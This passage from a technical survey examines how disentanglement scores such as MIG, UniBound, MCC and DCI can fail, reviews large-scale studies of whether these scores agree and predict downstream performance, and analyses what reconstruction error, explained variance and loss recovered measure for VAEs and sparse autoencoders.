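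MIG fails by its own standard here. Sepliarskaia and colleagues argue that when MIG is high, a change in a factor primarily affects one unit, but this example shows that isn't always true. A high MIG guarantees only that no other single unit has much information about the factor.

Tokui and Sato propose a stricter score, UniBound, which subtracts the information that all the other units have jointly:

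UniBound = (1/K) Σ_k max_j [I(z_j; v_k) − I(z_rest; v_k)]₊ / H(v_k)

Here z_rest stands for every unit except z_j, and the plus sign means that negative differences count as zero. For the units a, b and a XOR b, UniBound is 0.

They measured the difference with what they call a redundancy attack, which appends a noisy, rotated copy of a clean representation to that representation. The noise can be arbitrarily weak relative to the copy. Their worked example has five normally distributed factors, and each original unit equals its factor plus noise of standard deviation 0.1. Before the attack, the gap for each factor is ½ ln 101 = 2.31 nats. As the noise in the copy approaches zero, the gap falls only to ½ ln 65 = 2.09 nats, because each appended unit on its own contains at most 0.22 nats of information about any factor. MIG keeps 90% of its value although the representation now contains every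 factor twice, whereas UniBound falls to 0.

They also describe a synergy attack, which hides each factor behind noise and stores the noise in additional units. MIG falls towards 0 under this attack, which is correct because no single unit is informative any more.

Trained VAEs showed a milder form of the same problem. On dSprites, FactorVAE had a higher MIG than β-VAE but a low UniBound, and its bounds indicated redundancy for shape, scale and both positions. Tokui and Sato suspect that FactorVAE's penalty removed the dependence between pairs of units but not among larger groups. In β-TCVAE, scale and both positions were disentangled and orientation was synergistic. These labels are approximate, since they come from comparing plotted bounds while ignoring the error bars, and the plots include only the better half of eight training runs. They are still good evidence that models with similar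 scores can have different faults.

UniBound is still 1 for the packed unit 2a + b, because it is also computed one factor at a time.

### Tests on constructed encoders

In February 2026, Joshi and colleagues carried out the broadest test of this kind. They generated the factors, computed the units from them with a known formula, and scored the result. Since they trained no encoder, poor training could not explain a wrong score. Most experiments used five factors, 1,000 samples and five random seeds.

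They ask four things of a score:

1. It should not change when the factors become correlated and the encoder stays the same.
2. It should be 1 if the encoder recovers everything that varies independently, and below 1 otherwise.
3. It should not change when an encoder represents the same factors equally well with more units.
4. It should be close to 0 for a representation unrelated to the factors.

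The second requirement matters when some factors determine others. In their example of an electrical circuit, temperature determines resistance, and current and resistance determine voltage. The four quantities have only two degrees of freedom, so two units can be enough to represent all four.

No score met all four requirements. Their verdicts for the scores already introduced were:

| Score | Correlated factors | Redundant factors | Extra units | Pure noise |
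| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCC | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| R² | Meets | Partly | Fails | Meets |
| DCI disentanglement | Partly | Partly | Fails | Partly |
| MIG | Fails | Fails | Fails | Partly |

**Correlated factors.** Correlation between factors raises MCC for an entangled encoder. Suppose each of two units encodes its own factor plus half of the other. The correlation between a unit and its factor is then 0.89 if the factors are independent, but 0.99 if they have a correlation of 0.9, even though the mixing is the same.

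MIG can give a low score to a perfect encoder when the factors are correlated. With at least five factors, such an encoder's score fell from about 0.8 when the factors were independent to about 0.2 when their correlation was 0.99. The score falls because a unit that encodes one factor also carries information about the factors correlated with it. For example, suppose factors a and b are bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each is copied by its own unit. If a and b agree 90% of the time, the unit that copies b has 0.53 bits of information about a, so the gap for a is 0.47 instead of the 1 it would be if they were independent. This makes MIG hard to use on real data, where factors such as the type and colour of a fruit tend to be correlated.

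The starting value of 0.8 is already too low, because an ideal encoder of independent factors should score 1. The missing 0.2 must come from how the experiment estimated information and entropy.

**Redundant factors.** MCC was 1.0 even when the encoder kept only one of ten factors, because it scores only the pairs it can match. MIG fell as the encoder dropped factors, even when the first one dropped was the cube of another and dropping it lost no information. An exact calculation also shows that if one factor is a copy of another and each has its own unit, MIG is 0 because both units determine both factors. Deleting one of the units raises MIG to 1.

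MIG and MCC both fell when a factor was split among more and more units, even though the units together still determined it. Adding one exact copy of each unit lowers a perfect MIG score to 0. DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 for an entangled encoder as the number of units grew from 1.5 to 10 per factor, although every unit was still a mixture of all the factors. A researcher comparing a small model with a large one could mistake that rise for progress.

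MCC reached 0.83 for random numbers when there were half as many units as samples and as many units as factors. This happens because MCC uses the best match for each factor, and with many units and few samples, some units will match by chance. Joshi and colleagues estimate this effect as √(2 ln m / n) for m units and n samples, but the formula gives only 0.48 where they observed 0.83. They attribute the difference to small samples.

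The formula's result also depends on the actual numbers of units and samples, not just their ratio. It gives 0.48 for 10 units and 20 samples but 0.11 for 500 units and 1,000 samples, so the 0.83 doesn't apply to every experiment with the same ratio. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the formula, is to score a random representation with the same numbers of samples, units and factors, and report that score beside the real result.

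MIG also gave scores noticeably above 0 for noise, though Joshi and colleagues count this as a partial failure. Subtracting the second-highest mutual information probably reduces the error, because chance raises that estimate as well as the highest one.

**Sample size.** With 50 samples, MIG returned no value for any combination of factors and encoder. Joshi and colleagues recommend at least 500 samples for information-based scores, which roughly agrees with Carbonneau and colleagues' finding that 1,000 gave a fair estimate of MIG. Most VAE studies use 10,000, so small samples are a bigger risk where labels are scarce than on dSprites.

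The main limit of these experiments is that Joshi and colleagues constructed the encoders instead of training them. The experiments show that a score can fail in a given situation, but not how often training produces that situation. They also leave out noisy encoders and discrete factors, the conditions for which Chen and colleagues designed MIG, so the MIG results are most informative about its use on continuous factors. Joshi and colleagues gave MIG less attention than the other scores because, of the 62 papers they reviewed on recovering true factors, 25 relied on MCC and none used MIG.

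### What MIG assumes

A defender of MIG can reply that every score works only under certain conditions, and that users are responsible for failures outside them. Chen and colleagues say openly that MIG enforces alignment with single units, and they say its only limit is whether the mutual information can be estimated. Joshi and colleagues accept this kind of argument for other scores. They consider MCC, DCI and R² all reliable when there are enough samples, the factors are independent, and there are as many units as factors.

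For MIG, the examples and experiments above imply a longer list of conditions:

- The researcher knows the value of each scored factor for every input. Other factors may remain unmeasured: MIG stayed at its maximum when Carbonneau and colleagues scored only some of the eight factors in a perfect representation.
- The factors are discrete, or the researcher has binned them, so that their entropy is positive.
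- The factors are statistically independent.
- Each factor fits naturally in one unit, which rules out angles and composite properties.
- The user wants factors to line up with single units and regards both rotation and duplication as faults.
- The sample is large enough, and the code has little enough noise, for the estimates to be accurate. When Carbonneau and colleagues added noise to a perfectly aligned code, information-based scores fell although the alignment had not changed.
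- No unit combines several factors.
- No group of units jointly repeats what the leading unit contains.

The reply works well for duplicated and rotated factors because MIG's definition plainly excludes both. It also works for correlated factors, since a researcher can check for correlation before computing MIG, and dSprites has none by design.

A user can't confirm the last two conditions in advance, because they concern the representation and not the data. Researchers compute a disentanglement score partly to find out whether a unit combines several factors or a group of units repeats the same factor. A high MIG doesn't confirm the conditions afterwards either. A user can check the first with little extra computation, using the table of mutual informations already computed for MIG. Checking the second requires the joint information of many units, which is easy to compute for a VAE with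 a known Gaussian code but hard to estimate from samples alone.

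## Do disentanglement scores agree with one another and predict anything useful?

Hand-built representations show how a disentanglement score can fail, but not how often the same failures occur in trained models. Measuring that takes thousands of trained models, each evaluated with several scores. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) trained such a collection for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They had planned a neutral benchmark of VAE methods, but the results led them to dispute several common beliefs, including that these methods reliably disentangle factors without labels.

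The 2018 version covered more than 12,000 models, six scores and seven datasets. In 2020, Locatello and colleagues added a seventh score and an eighth dataset, bringing the total to more than 14,000 models. They trained 1,800 models on each dataset, one for each combination of six methods, six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds. Regularisation strength is the weight on a method's penalty, such as β in the β-VAE, and the seed fixes the random choices in training.

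### Why a method needs labels or assumptions

The study opens with the impossibility theorem mentioned earlier: infinitely many ways of remixing independent factors leave the distribution of the data unchanged.

The proof builds such a remix, a one-to-one function f, in four steps:

1. Replace each factor's value with its percentile, which gives independent uniform variables.
2. Replace each percentile with the standard normal value at that percentile.
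3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. Independent standard normal variables keep their joint distribution under any rotation, but each output now mixes all the inputs.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, which restores the original distributions.

For example, suppose two factors are uniform between 0 and 1, and step 3 mixes its inputs a and b into (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The pair (0.5, 0.5) stays the same, but (0.5, 0.9) becomes (0.82, 0.18), so changing only the second factor changes both outputs.

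A generator that first undoes f would produce the same images from the new factors, so the images alone cannot determine which factors are the true ones.

The theorem concerns arbitrary data, so it doesn't prove that existing methods fail on real images. A network's architecture or penalty may favour the factors that people care about. Locatello and colleagues call such preferences inductive biases, and they tested experimentally whether the biases of existing methods are enough.

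### How much depends on luck

To find out what determines a model's score, Locatello and colleagues predicted it from the training method alone, and then from the method and regularisation strength together. The results for MIG were:

| Dataset | Variance explained by method | By method and strength | Left to the seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dSprites | 27% | 71% | 29% |
| Color-dSprites | 25% | 75% | 25% |
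| Noisy-dSprites | 10% | 29% | 71% |
| Scream-dSprites | 45% | 66% | 34% |
| Shapes3D | 21% | 57% | 43% |
| Cars3D | 34% | 60% | 40% |
| SmallNORB | 72% | 89% | 11% |
| MPI3D | 45% | 56% | 44% |

On average, the choice of method explains 35% of the variance in MIG, and the random seed explains 37%. When a paper compares two methods using a few runs of each, an apparent improvement could therefore easily be due to luck. No method was consistently the best, but the researchers fixed the six regularisation strengths for each method in advance, and other strengths might have changed the ranking.

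This collection includes good models, but a user without labels needs a way to find them. Locatello and colleagues tested four quantities that need no labels: reconstruction error, the KL divergence, the full training objective, and the statistical dependence between units. Some of these correlated with some disentanglement scores on some datasets, but the researchers found no pattern clear enough to use for choosing a model.

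They also tried choosing the method and strength on one dataset and using them on another. They counted how often this choice did at least as well as a random one:

| | Different dataset | Same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different score | 52.7% | 62.1% |
| Same score | 59.6% | 81.9% |

A blind guess among 36 combinations would succeed about 51% of the time, slightly more than half because of ties. Tuning on a labelled dataset such as dSprites therefore gives only a small advantage on other datasets, and it can't separate good random seeds from bad ones.

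With a little supervision, reconstruction error can help identify disentangled models. In *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images of a robot finger and a cube, with seven partly correlated factors. Half of the models were trained on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in exactly one factor, with no label for which one. Only models trained on pairs fully separated the factors, and 29% of these had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99. Among the models trained on pairs, lower reconstruction error was strongly associated with higher MIG and DCI, so a researcher could use it to choose a model. This result depends on the paired training, so it doesn't support choosing unsupervised models by reconstruction error.

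### Whether the scores agree

The seven scores in the 2020 study included the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, MIG, DCI disentanglement and SAP. The other two were Modularity, which checks whether a unit contains information about more than one factor, and the interventional robustness score (IRS), which measures how far a unit's value moves when someone changes factors that should not affect it.

On dSprites, Color-dSprites and Scream-dSprites, all the scores except Modularity and, to some extent, IRS ranked the models in similar orders. The rankings agreed mildly on the other five datasets. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores agreed most closely, as did MIG and DCI disentanglement.

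The agreement between MIG and DCI disentanglement is surprising, because MIG measures compactness and DCI disentanglement measures modularity. To investigate, Locatello and colleagues split each score into a table that relates units to factors and a formula that reduces the table to one number. When they applied all the formulas to the same table, MIG agreed best with SAP and DCI completeness, as expected in theory. SAP normally builds its table with a linear classifier, which gives many weak relations between units and factors, and these hide its similarity to MIG.

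The scores also agree partly because of the models tested. Most of these VAEs either gave a factor its own unit or mixed several factors across several units, and few spread one factor cleanly over several units. Compactness and modularity therefore tended to be high or low together. The constructed counterexamples, in which one is perfect and the other is zero, are possible but were not typical of these models.

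Metrics that agree across thousands of models can still rank two of them in opposite orders. One FactorVAE trained on Shapes3D had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI disentanglement of 0.77. A DIP-VAE-I model had half the MIG, 0.33, but a higher DCI disentanglement, 0.94. When the researchers varied one unit at a time, the two models looked similarly disentangled, and they thought the DIP-VAE-I model was arguably better.

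### Learning from fewer examples

The usual argument for disentanglement is that a model trained on the representation will need fewer examples if each factor already has its own unit. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training classifiers to predict the factors from the representation. For each representation, they divided the classifiers' accuracy after training on 100 examples by their accuracy after training on 10,000. Representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios.

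This ratio is an imperfect measure because it ignores how high the accuracy is. A representation that gives 25% accuracy at both sizes gets a perfect 1, while one that improves from 70% to 90% gets only 0.78. Some models with poor accuracy got high ratios for this reason.

The one partial exception was on Shapes3D, where higher MIG and DCI scores went with better efficiency when the classifier was gradient-boosted decision trees. This is probably because a decision tree splits on one unit at a time, so it benefits when a factor has its own unit. Logistic regression has less need for that because it can combine units freely. Bertrand's *Synergies Between Disentanglement and Sparsity* similarly reports better generalisation when disentangled representations feed sparse predictors, which use only a few of their inputs.

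Predicting a factor is also a very simple task. *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2019) used a harder one, solving puzzles like those in Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of images with the last one missing. One to three factors, such as object colour, stay constant along each row, and the solver must choose the missing image from six candidates.

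In one study, researchers trained 360 VAEs on images from modified versions of dSprites and Shapes3D, then trained ten networks on each VAE's representation to solve reasoning puzzles. Early in the reasoning networks' training, their accuracy correlated strongly with the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores, slightly less with DCI disentanglement, and only weakly with MIG and SAP. After 100,000 training steps, these correlations had largely disappeared, and reconstruction error had become a much better predictor. Lower reconstruction error was linked to higher accuracy mainly among the worse half of the models, probably because the better half already retained enough information.

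This is the most encouraging evidence for disentanglement, but it is less encouraging for MIG. "Few examples" here means up to 640,000 puzzles, because the early period lasted up to 20,000 steps of 32 new puzzles each.

### Separating disentanglement from information

These correlations share a weakness, because models with high disentanglement scores often retain more information too. Suppose one VAE encodes shape, colour and position in separate units, and another does the same for colour and position but loses shape. The second has a gap of zero for shape, so its MIG is lower, and it will also do worse on any task that involves shape. Across many such models, MIG would predict success even if separating the factors had no benefit.

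Van Steenkiste and colleagues argued that their models mostly gave good reconstructions, so differences in accuracy should come from how the information was encoded. Nai, Wen and colleagues disagreed in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024), arguing that the earlier study had underestimated how accurately a linear classifier could read the factors from each representation, which they call informativeness. They repeated the puzzle experiment with two controls.

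Their first control was a set of representations that contain much information but are poorly disentangled. Alongside 360 VAEs they trained 360 models with BYOL, a method that gives similar codes to altered copies of the same image and has no penalty that encourages disentanglement. They trained five relation networks and five transformers on each representation, 7,200 reasoning models in all. The best results, with a disentanglement score called MED in brackets, were:

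| Dataset and reasoning model | VAEs | BYOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shapes3D, relation network | 84.8% (0.60) | 87.1% (0.13) |
| Shapes3D, transformer | 87.0% (0.68) | 88.0% (0.12) |
| Modified dSprites, relation network | 68.7% (0.29) | 72.2% (0.13) |
| Modified dSprites, transformer | 66.4% (0.29) | 78.1% (0.13) |

The accuracy of reasoning models using the same representation varied by several percentage points, so the three smaller differences don't show that BYOL is better, only that a much less disentangled representation can support this kind of reasoning about as well. For BYOL on Shapes3D with relation networks, accuracy tended to fall as MIG rose.

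For the second control, Nai and colleagues adjusted each VAE's disentanglement score by subtracting the average score of the five other VAEs closest to it in linear classification accuracy. For example, a model with a MIG of 0.30 whose neighbours average 0.25 gets an adjusted MIG of 0.05. The adjusted scores correlated only mildly with puzzle accuracy. Disentanglement gave a small advantage in roughly the first 2,000 steps, or 64,000 puzzles, but informativeness was the better predictor throughout.

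The second control, matching models on linear accuracy, may remove part of disentanglement's benefit. Linear accuracy depends on how easily a classifier can extract information as well as on how much information there is, and disentanglement may help by making factors easier to extract. The BYOL comparison doesn't have this problem, so it is the stronger evidence that disentanglement is unnecessary for these puzzles. But BYOL differs from a VAE in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much disentanglement contributes when everything else is equal.

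A cleaner experiment would be to rotate a disentangled representation and train the same downstream model on the original and rotated versions. Since rotation loses no information, any difference in performance would come from how the factors align with the units.

The confound also affects *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020), which repeated the puzzle test on Shapes3D with models trained on pairs of images. Lower reconstruction loss correlated with higher accuracy when the reasoning network had been trained on few puzzles. In models trained on image pairs, low reconstruction loss also tends to accompany disentanglement, so either property could explain the higher accuracy.

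### Several tasks at once

If disentangled representations are good for general use, they should help most when one representation has to serve many tasks. Maziarka, Nowak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relationship Between Disentanglement and Multi-Task Learning*, created ten tasks for each of three datasets by passing the true factors through networks with random weights. They then trained a network to predict all ten answers from a fixed representation. Its errors (root mean squared, lower is better) were:

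| Representation | dSprites | Shapes3D | MPI3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True factors | 150.2 | 73.0 | 108.6 |
| Plain autoencoder | 80.1 | 114.9 | 150.2 |
| VAE | 63.3 | 132.1 | 194.9 |
| FactorVAE | 91.9 | 118.4 | 151.6 |

FactorVAE had the best disentanglement scores of the three learned representations, but its errors were higher on every dataset than those of the plain autoencoder, which has no penalty to encourage disentanglement. The true factors gave clearly the best results on Shapes3D and MPI3D but clearly the worst on dSprites. The researchers computed the answers from these factors, so the factors contained all the necessary information, and the dSprites result must reflect how the network used its inputs. Maziarka and colleagues reasonably call the evidence inconclusive, and each figure comes from only three runs.

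They also found that encoders trained on ten tasks had higher disentanglement scores than encoders trained on one. The ten-task encoders also retained more information, as shown by a decoder that could rebuild sharp images from their codes but only blurry ones from the single-task codes.

### New conditions and new combinations

The theoretical case for disentanglement is stronger when the later model is used in conditions that were absent from its training. Suppose a is a cube's position and b is its colour, and a predictor of position is trained only on cubes with b = 0. If each factor has its own unit, the predictor learns to use the unit for position, and a new colour doesn't affect it. If the units are instead (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, they are identical throughout training, so a decision tree might use only the first. Its estimate of position would be wrong by 1 for a cube with b =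 1. Both representations contain the same information, so this benefit would come from disentanglement itself.

Dittadi and colleagues tested this kind of transfer by training predictors on some cube colours and testing them on others, and also on photographs of a real robot. Disentanglement predicted performance under these shifts well. However, MIG and DCI also correlated strongly with how well tree-based models predicted the factors under ordinary conditions, so the more disentangled representations may have done better partly because they were more informative. Nai and colleagues criticise this study, among others, for paying too little attention to informativeness.

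Researchers also hoped that disentanglement would help with combinatorial generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar factors, such as a heart on the right after training only on hearts on the left. The findings are mostly negative. Montero and colleagues tested this ability on combinations they held out by hand, and Xu and colleagues used random splits. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) reports that both groups found disentanglement in VAEs to be either uncorrelated or inversely correlated with this ability.

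The question is still under debate, according to *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025), which notes that Montero and colleagues studied only certain architectures and that other researchers have found benefits in specific settings. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report one positive result in *Factorized Disentangled Representation Learning for Interpretable Radio Frequency Fingerprint*, where they identify radio transmitters by small hardware imperfections in their signals. Each part of their disentangling system improved identification. But one part trains the representation to make the factors easy to classify, which could improve identification even if the factors were not separated. Like Carbonneau and colleagues, they consider compactness less important than modularity.

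In August 2026, *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* still called the relationship between disentanglement and combinatorial generalization unclear. It cites a 2024 study by Montero and colleagues, which found that highly disentangled models could still fail on new combinations when the factors interact. Separate units for two factors don't guarantee that a decoder has learned how those factors jointly affect an image.

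## What does reconstruction error measure?

Reconstruction error is usually the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction. A low value shows that the code and the decoder together keep most of the variation in the data, but not what any unit of the code means or whether the small part lost was important. In the puzzle experiments of van Steenkiste and colleagues, reconstruction error ended up predicting accuracy better than any disentanglement score.

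### Squared error as a probability

Suppose a decoder outputs a rebuilt image x̂ with D pixels, and the model assumes that each true pixel equals the rebuilt one plus independent normal noise of variance s². The negative log-probability of the true image is then

−ln p(x | z) = ‖x − x̂‖² / (2s²) + (D/2) ln(2πs²)

If s stays fixed, the second term is the same for every image, so the model that minimises the squared error also maximises the probability.

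The choice of s still matters in a VAE because it sets the weight of reconstruction against the KL penalty. Multiplying the whole objective by 2s² gives ‖x − x̂‖² + 2s²β × KL, up to a constant, so doubling s² has the same effect as doubling β. Code that averages the squared error over 4,096 pixels instead of summing it makes the effective β 4,096 times larger. Models from two papers that both report β = 4 may therefore have been trained with very different effective penalties.

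### Explained variance

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the data. If every value becomes ten times larger, the error becomes a hundred times larger. Researchers therefore often report explained variance, which *SharedSAE* (2026) defines for language-model activations as

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation and the sums run over all inputs. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always predicting the mean scores 0. Anything worse than the mean gets a negative score.

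Similar formulas can give very different results. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is 9 half the time and 11 the other half. Always predicting 10 explains none of the variance, but dividing each squared error by x² gives an average error of only about 1%. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the squared error with the variance of the difference x − x̂. This version ignores constant offsets, so a reconstruction that is always 5 too high would score a perfect 1.

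*Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) warns against comparing normalised errors between models with different input distributions, even when the errors are calculated with the same formula, because some inputs are harder to reconstruct than others.

### What a low error establishes

A low error limits how much uncertainty about the input can remain once the code is known. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024), in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations*, derive such a limit from two facts. No prediction from z can have a smaller average squared error than the variance of x that remains given z, and a normal distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given variance. In one dimension this gives

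h(x | z) ≤ ½ log₂(2πe × error)

where h is the entropy of a continuous variable, in bits. Each fourfold reduction in error lowers the limit by one bit. With several dimensions, the limits for each of them add up.

A high reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean that the code is missing information, because the error can come from a poor decoder. For example, a code could consist of all the pixels of an image, scrambled in the same way for every image. A decoder that outputs the code unchanged would have a large error, but a decoder that reverses the scrambling would have an error of zero.

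### Why the error doesn't depend on what each unit means

Let f be the encoder and g the decoder, so that the reconstruction of x is g(f(x)). Now choose any invertible function R, replace the encoder with one that outputs R(f(x)), and have the decoder apply R⁻¹ before g. The new reconstruction is

g(R⁻¹(R(f(x)))) = g(f(x))

The reconstructions are unchanged, so the error is too, but each unit may now encode different information. If R is a rotation, an ordinary neural network can combine R⁻¹ with the first layer of its decoder, so the new model can use the same architecture.

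*Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)* (Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius, 2018) illustrates this with faces. Suppose three units encode the direction a face is turned (a), skin brightness (s) and hair length (h). After a rotation, the first unit contains 0.75a + 0.25s + 0.61h, and the other two contain similar mixtures. A decoder can rebuild the faces equally well from the rotated code, but none of the rotated units has a simple meaning. The mixed pair (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 from earlier is a two-dimensional case.

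In a sparse autoencoder, the sparsity rule excludes most of these changes, because rotating a sparse code usually makes most of its units non-zero.

### Why a VAE prefers some axes

Rotation doesn't change the standard normal prior in the KL penalty. Rolínek and colleagues prove that it doesn't change the full VAE objective either, provided the noise rotates with the code. A standard VAE usually can't rotate its noise, because it draws the noise for each unit independently, and rotating noise with unequal σ values would make it correlated between units.

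Their worked example shows how this creates a preference. A linear decoder turns two units x and y into three outputs, 4x + y, −3x + y and 5x − y. Noise in the units then adds an average squared error of

50σ_x² + 3σ_y²

where 50 = 4² + 3² + 5² and 3 = 1² + 1² + 1². When the noise is small, the KL penalty depends on it almost entirely through ln σ_x + ln σ_y, so a fixed penalty fixes the product σ_xσ_y. If the product is 0.01, the best choice is to give x much less noise than y, for an added error of 0.245.

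If the code rotates by 45 degrees and the decoder compensates, the added error becomes 30.5σ_x² + 22.5σ_y². Both units now affect the output strongly, so giving one of them more precision gains little. The minimum rises to 0.524, more than twice its value before the rotation, although the reconstructions from the mean code haven't changed. The lowest possible value is 0.232, at an angle slightly different from the original, where the two units' effects on the output are at right angles.

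PCA finds directions of the same kind, which explains the paper's title, but these may not be the true factors. If two factors affect the image equally strongly and at right angles, the noise adds the same error under every rotation, so minimizing that error does not separate them. Horizontal and vertical position in dSprites may come close to this case, which could help explain why the position units in one of Chen and colleagues' models were not aligned with the axes.

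Rolínek and colleagues tested this explanation by training a β-VAE whose encoder could also output correlated noise. On dSprites, it averaged 0.12 on a version of MIG adapted for continuous factors, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary β-VAE and 0.09 for a plain autoencoder with no noise. Scores varied considerably between runs, but the result suggests that most of the alignment came from restricting the encoder to uncorrelated noise rather than from reconstruction.

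### A missing dot

Squared error gives every pixel the same weight. Suppose a 64 by 64 image contains a 3 by 3 pixel dot, and the reconstruction leaves it out but is otherwise perfect. With an error of 1 for each missing pixel, the average error is 9/4096, or about 0.002. Drawing a 16 by 16 square one pixel too far to the right gets 32 pixels wrong and adds about 0.008, more than three times as much. If the dot is a tumour in a scan or a ball in a video game, leaving it out is a much more serious mistake than shifting the square, even though it adds less to the error.

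Explained variance has the same weakness. In a hypothetical dataset of black images, a white 20 by 20 pixel square appears half the time in one fixed place, and a white 3 by 3 dot independently appears half the time in another. Each image holds 2 bits of information, one for the square and one for the dot. A model that draws the square perfectly and always paints the dot's pixels mid-grey leaves 2.25 of the total variance of 102.25 unexplained. Its explained variance is 97.8%, although the model has lost half of the information.

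Training can produce this result even when it works correctly. With s = 1, drawing the dot correctly improves the reconstruction term by 2.25/2, or 1.1 nats on average. Encoding whether the dot is there takes at least 0.69 nats of KL, which is a penalty of 2.8 nats at β = 4, so the objective is better without the dot. Drawing the square adds the same penalty but improves the reconstruction term by 50 nats.

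Sparse autoencoders have an extreme version of the problem. In many language models, a few dimensions take enormous values on certain tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. If w is the share of variance in that direction, the total unexplained fraction is

w × (unexplained fraction along it) + (1 − w) × (unexplained fraction elsewhere)

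SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost exactly, so it adds almost nothing to the total error. When that direction holds 99.9% of the variance, the fraction of variance missed in all other directions has a weight of only about a thousandth in the total. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

How much this affects published SAEs depends largely on preprocessing. For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries and two other public collections, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction was typically 2–5% larger than the overall unexplained fraction. It was about twice the overall fraction for Google's Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times for Qwen Scope. Leaving out the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values reduced the Qwen Scope ratio to about 1.03. Readers therefore need to know how researchers normalised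 or filtered the activations before they can interpret an explained variance of 99%.

The variance in the dominant direction can also be important, because language models use the massive values there to control where attention goes. An SAE that failed to reconstruct those values would seriously disrupt the model.

### Rate and distortion

For a VAE, a good reconstruction can come from the code or from the decoder's own knowledge of the data. Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017), in *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, separate these contributions by splitting the training objective in two. The distortion D is the average negative log-probability that the decoder gives to the true input, which is the reconstruction term. The rate R is the average KL penalty. Together they bound the mutual information between input and code:

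H − D ≤ I(x; z) ≤ R

Here H is the entropy of the data. With β = 1, the training objective is D + R, and its lowest possible value is H. A sufficiently flexible model can reach that value with R = H and D = 0, where the code holds all the information in the data, or with R = 0 and D = H, where it holds none of it. Any other split of H between R and D gives the same value of the objective.

The second extreme requires a decoder that can model the data without the code. One such decoder is PixelCNN++, which predicts each pixel from the earlier pixels as well as from the code. It can learn that a curved stroke usually continues, and what whole digits look like, without any information about the particular image in z. Alemi and colleagues trained a VAE with this decoder on black-and-white images of handwritten digits, changing only β:

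| β | Rate (nats) | Distortion (nats) | Sum | What the reconstructions preserve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.10 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | Nothing about the input |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | Digit and stroke width |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | Digit and individual style |
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | Nearly every pixel |

The first two models have almost the same objective value. But the first reconstructs an 8 as a 3, because its decoder generates a plausible digit regardless of the input. This is an extreme case of posterior collapse. The second keeps the kind of information a user would probably want. The last model has by far the lowest distortion, but the images it generates from random codes are very poor.

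Distortion distinguishes these four models because they share a decoder design, but it is harder to interpret when the decoders differ. PixelCNN++ reached a distortion of 80.6 nats with an empty code, whereas a decoder that predicts each pixel independently could reach the same figure only by relying heavily on its code. Models with the same distortion can therefore have very different amounts of information in their representations.

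Alemi and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset from a hidden yes-or-no variable that shared 0.5 nats of information with each observation. A VAE trained in the usual way matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was 0.0002 nats. When they trained the same model to reach a rate of 0.5 nats with as little distortion as possible, it recovered the hidden variable almost exactly. The usual objective failed in the same way from dozens of random starting points, so an unlucky start can't explain the failure. Alemi and colleagues recommend reporting rate and distortion separately, which needs no extra computation because training already computes both.

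### Inserting the reconstruction into the language model

An SAE reconstructs activations that a language model goes on to use, so researchers can measure how much the errors matter to that model. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the rest of the network, and measure the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual score:

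loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the unmodified model, L_SAE is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means that using the reconstruction does not increase the loss, and 0 means that it is no better than using zeros.

The score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the clean loss is 3.0 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.1. If replacing the activations with zeros raises the loss to 11, the SAE recovers 98.8% of the loss. *SharedSAE* uses the mean activation as the baseline instead. If that gives a loss of 5, the same SAE recovers only 95%.

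Gao and colleagues object that replacing activations with zeros raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Their SAE with 16 million units recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, but they would expect the resulting loss from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

The test fixes much of the weighting problem because it weights an error by its effect on predictions instead of its size, and the two can differ considerably. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) confirmed an earlier finding that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changes predictions much more than moving it the same distance in a random direction. The difference mostly shrank when the random directions followed the natural spread of the activations, though this varied by layer. Language models are evidently more sensitive to some directions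 than to others, but squared error weights all directions equally.

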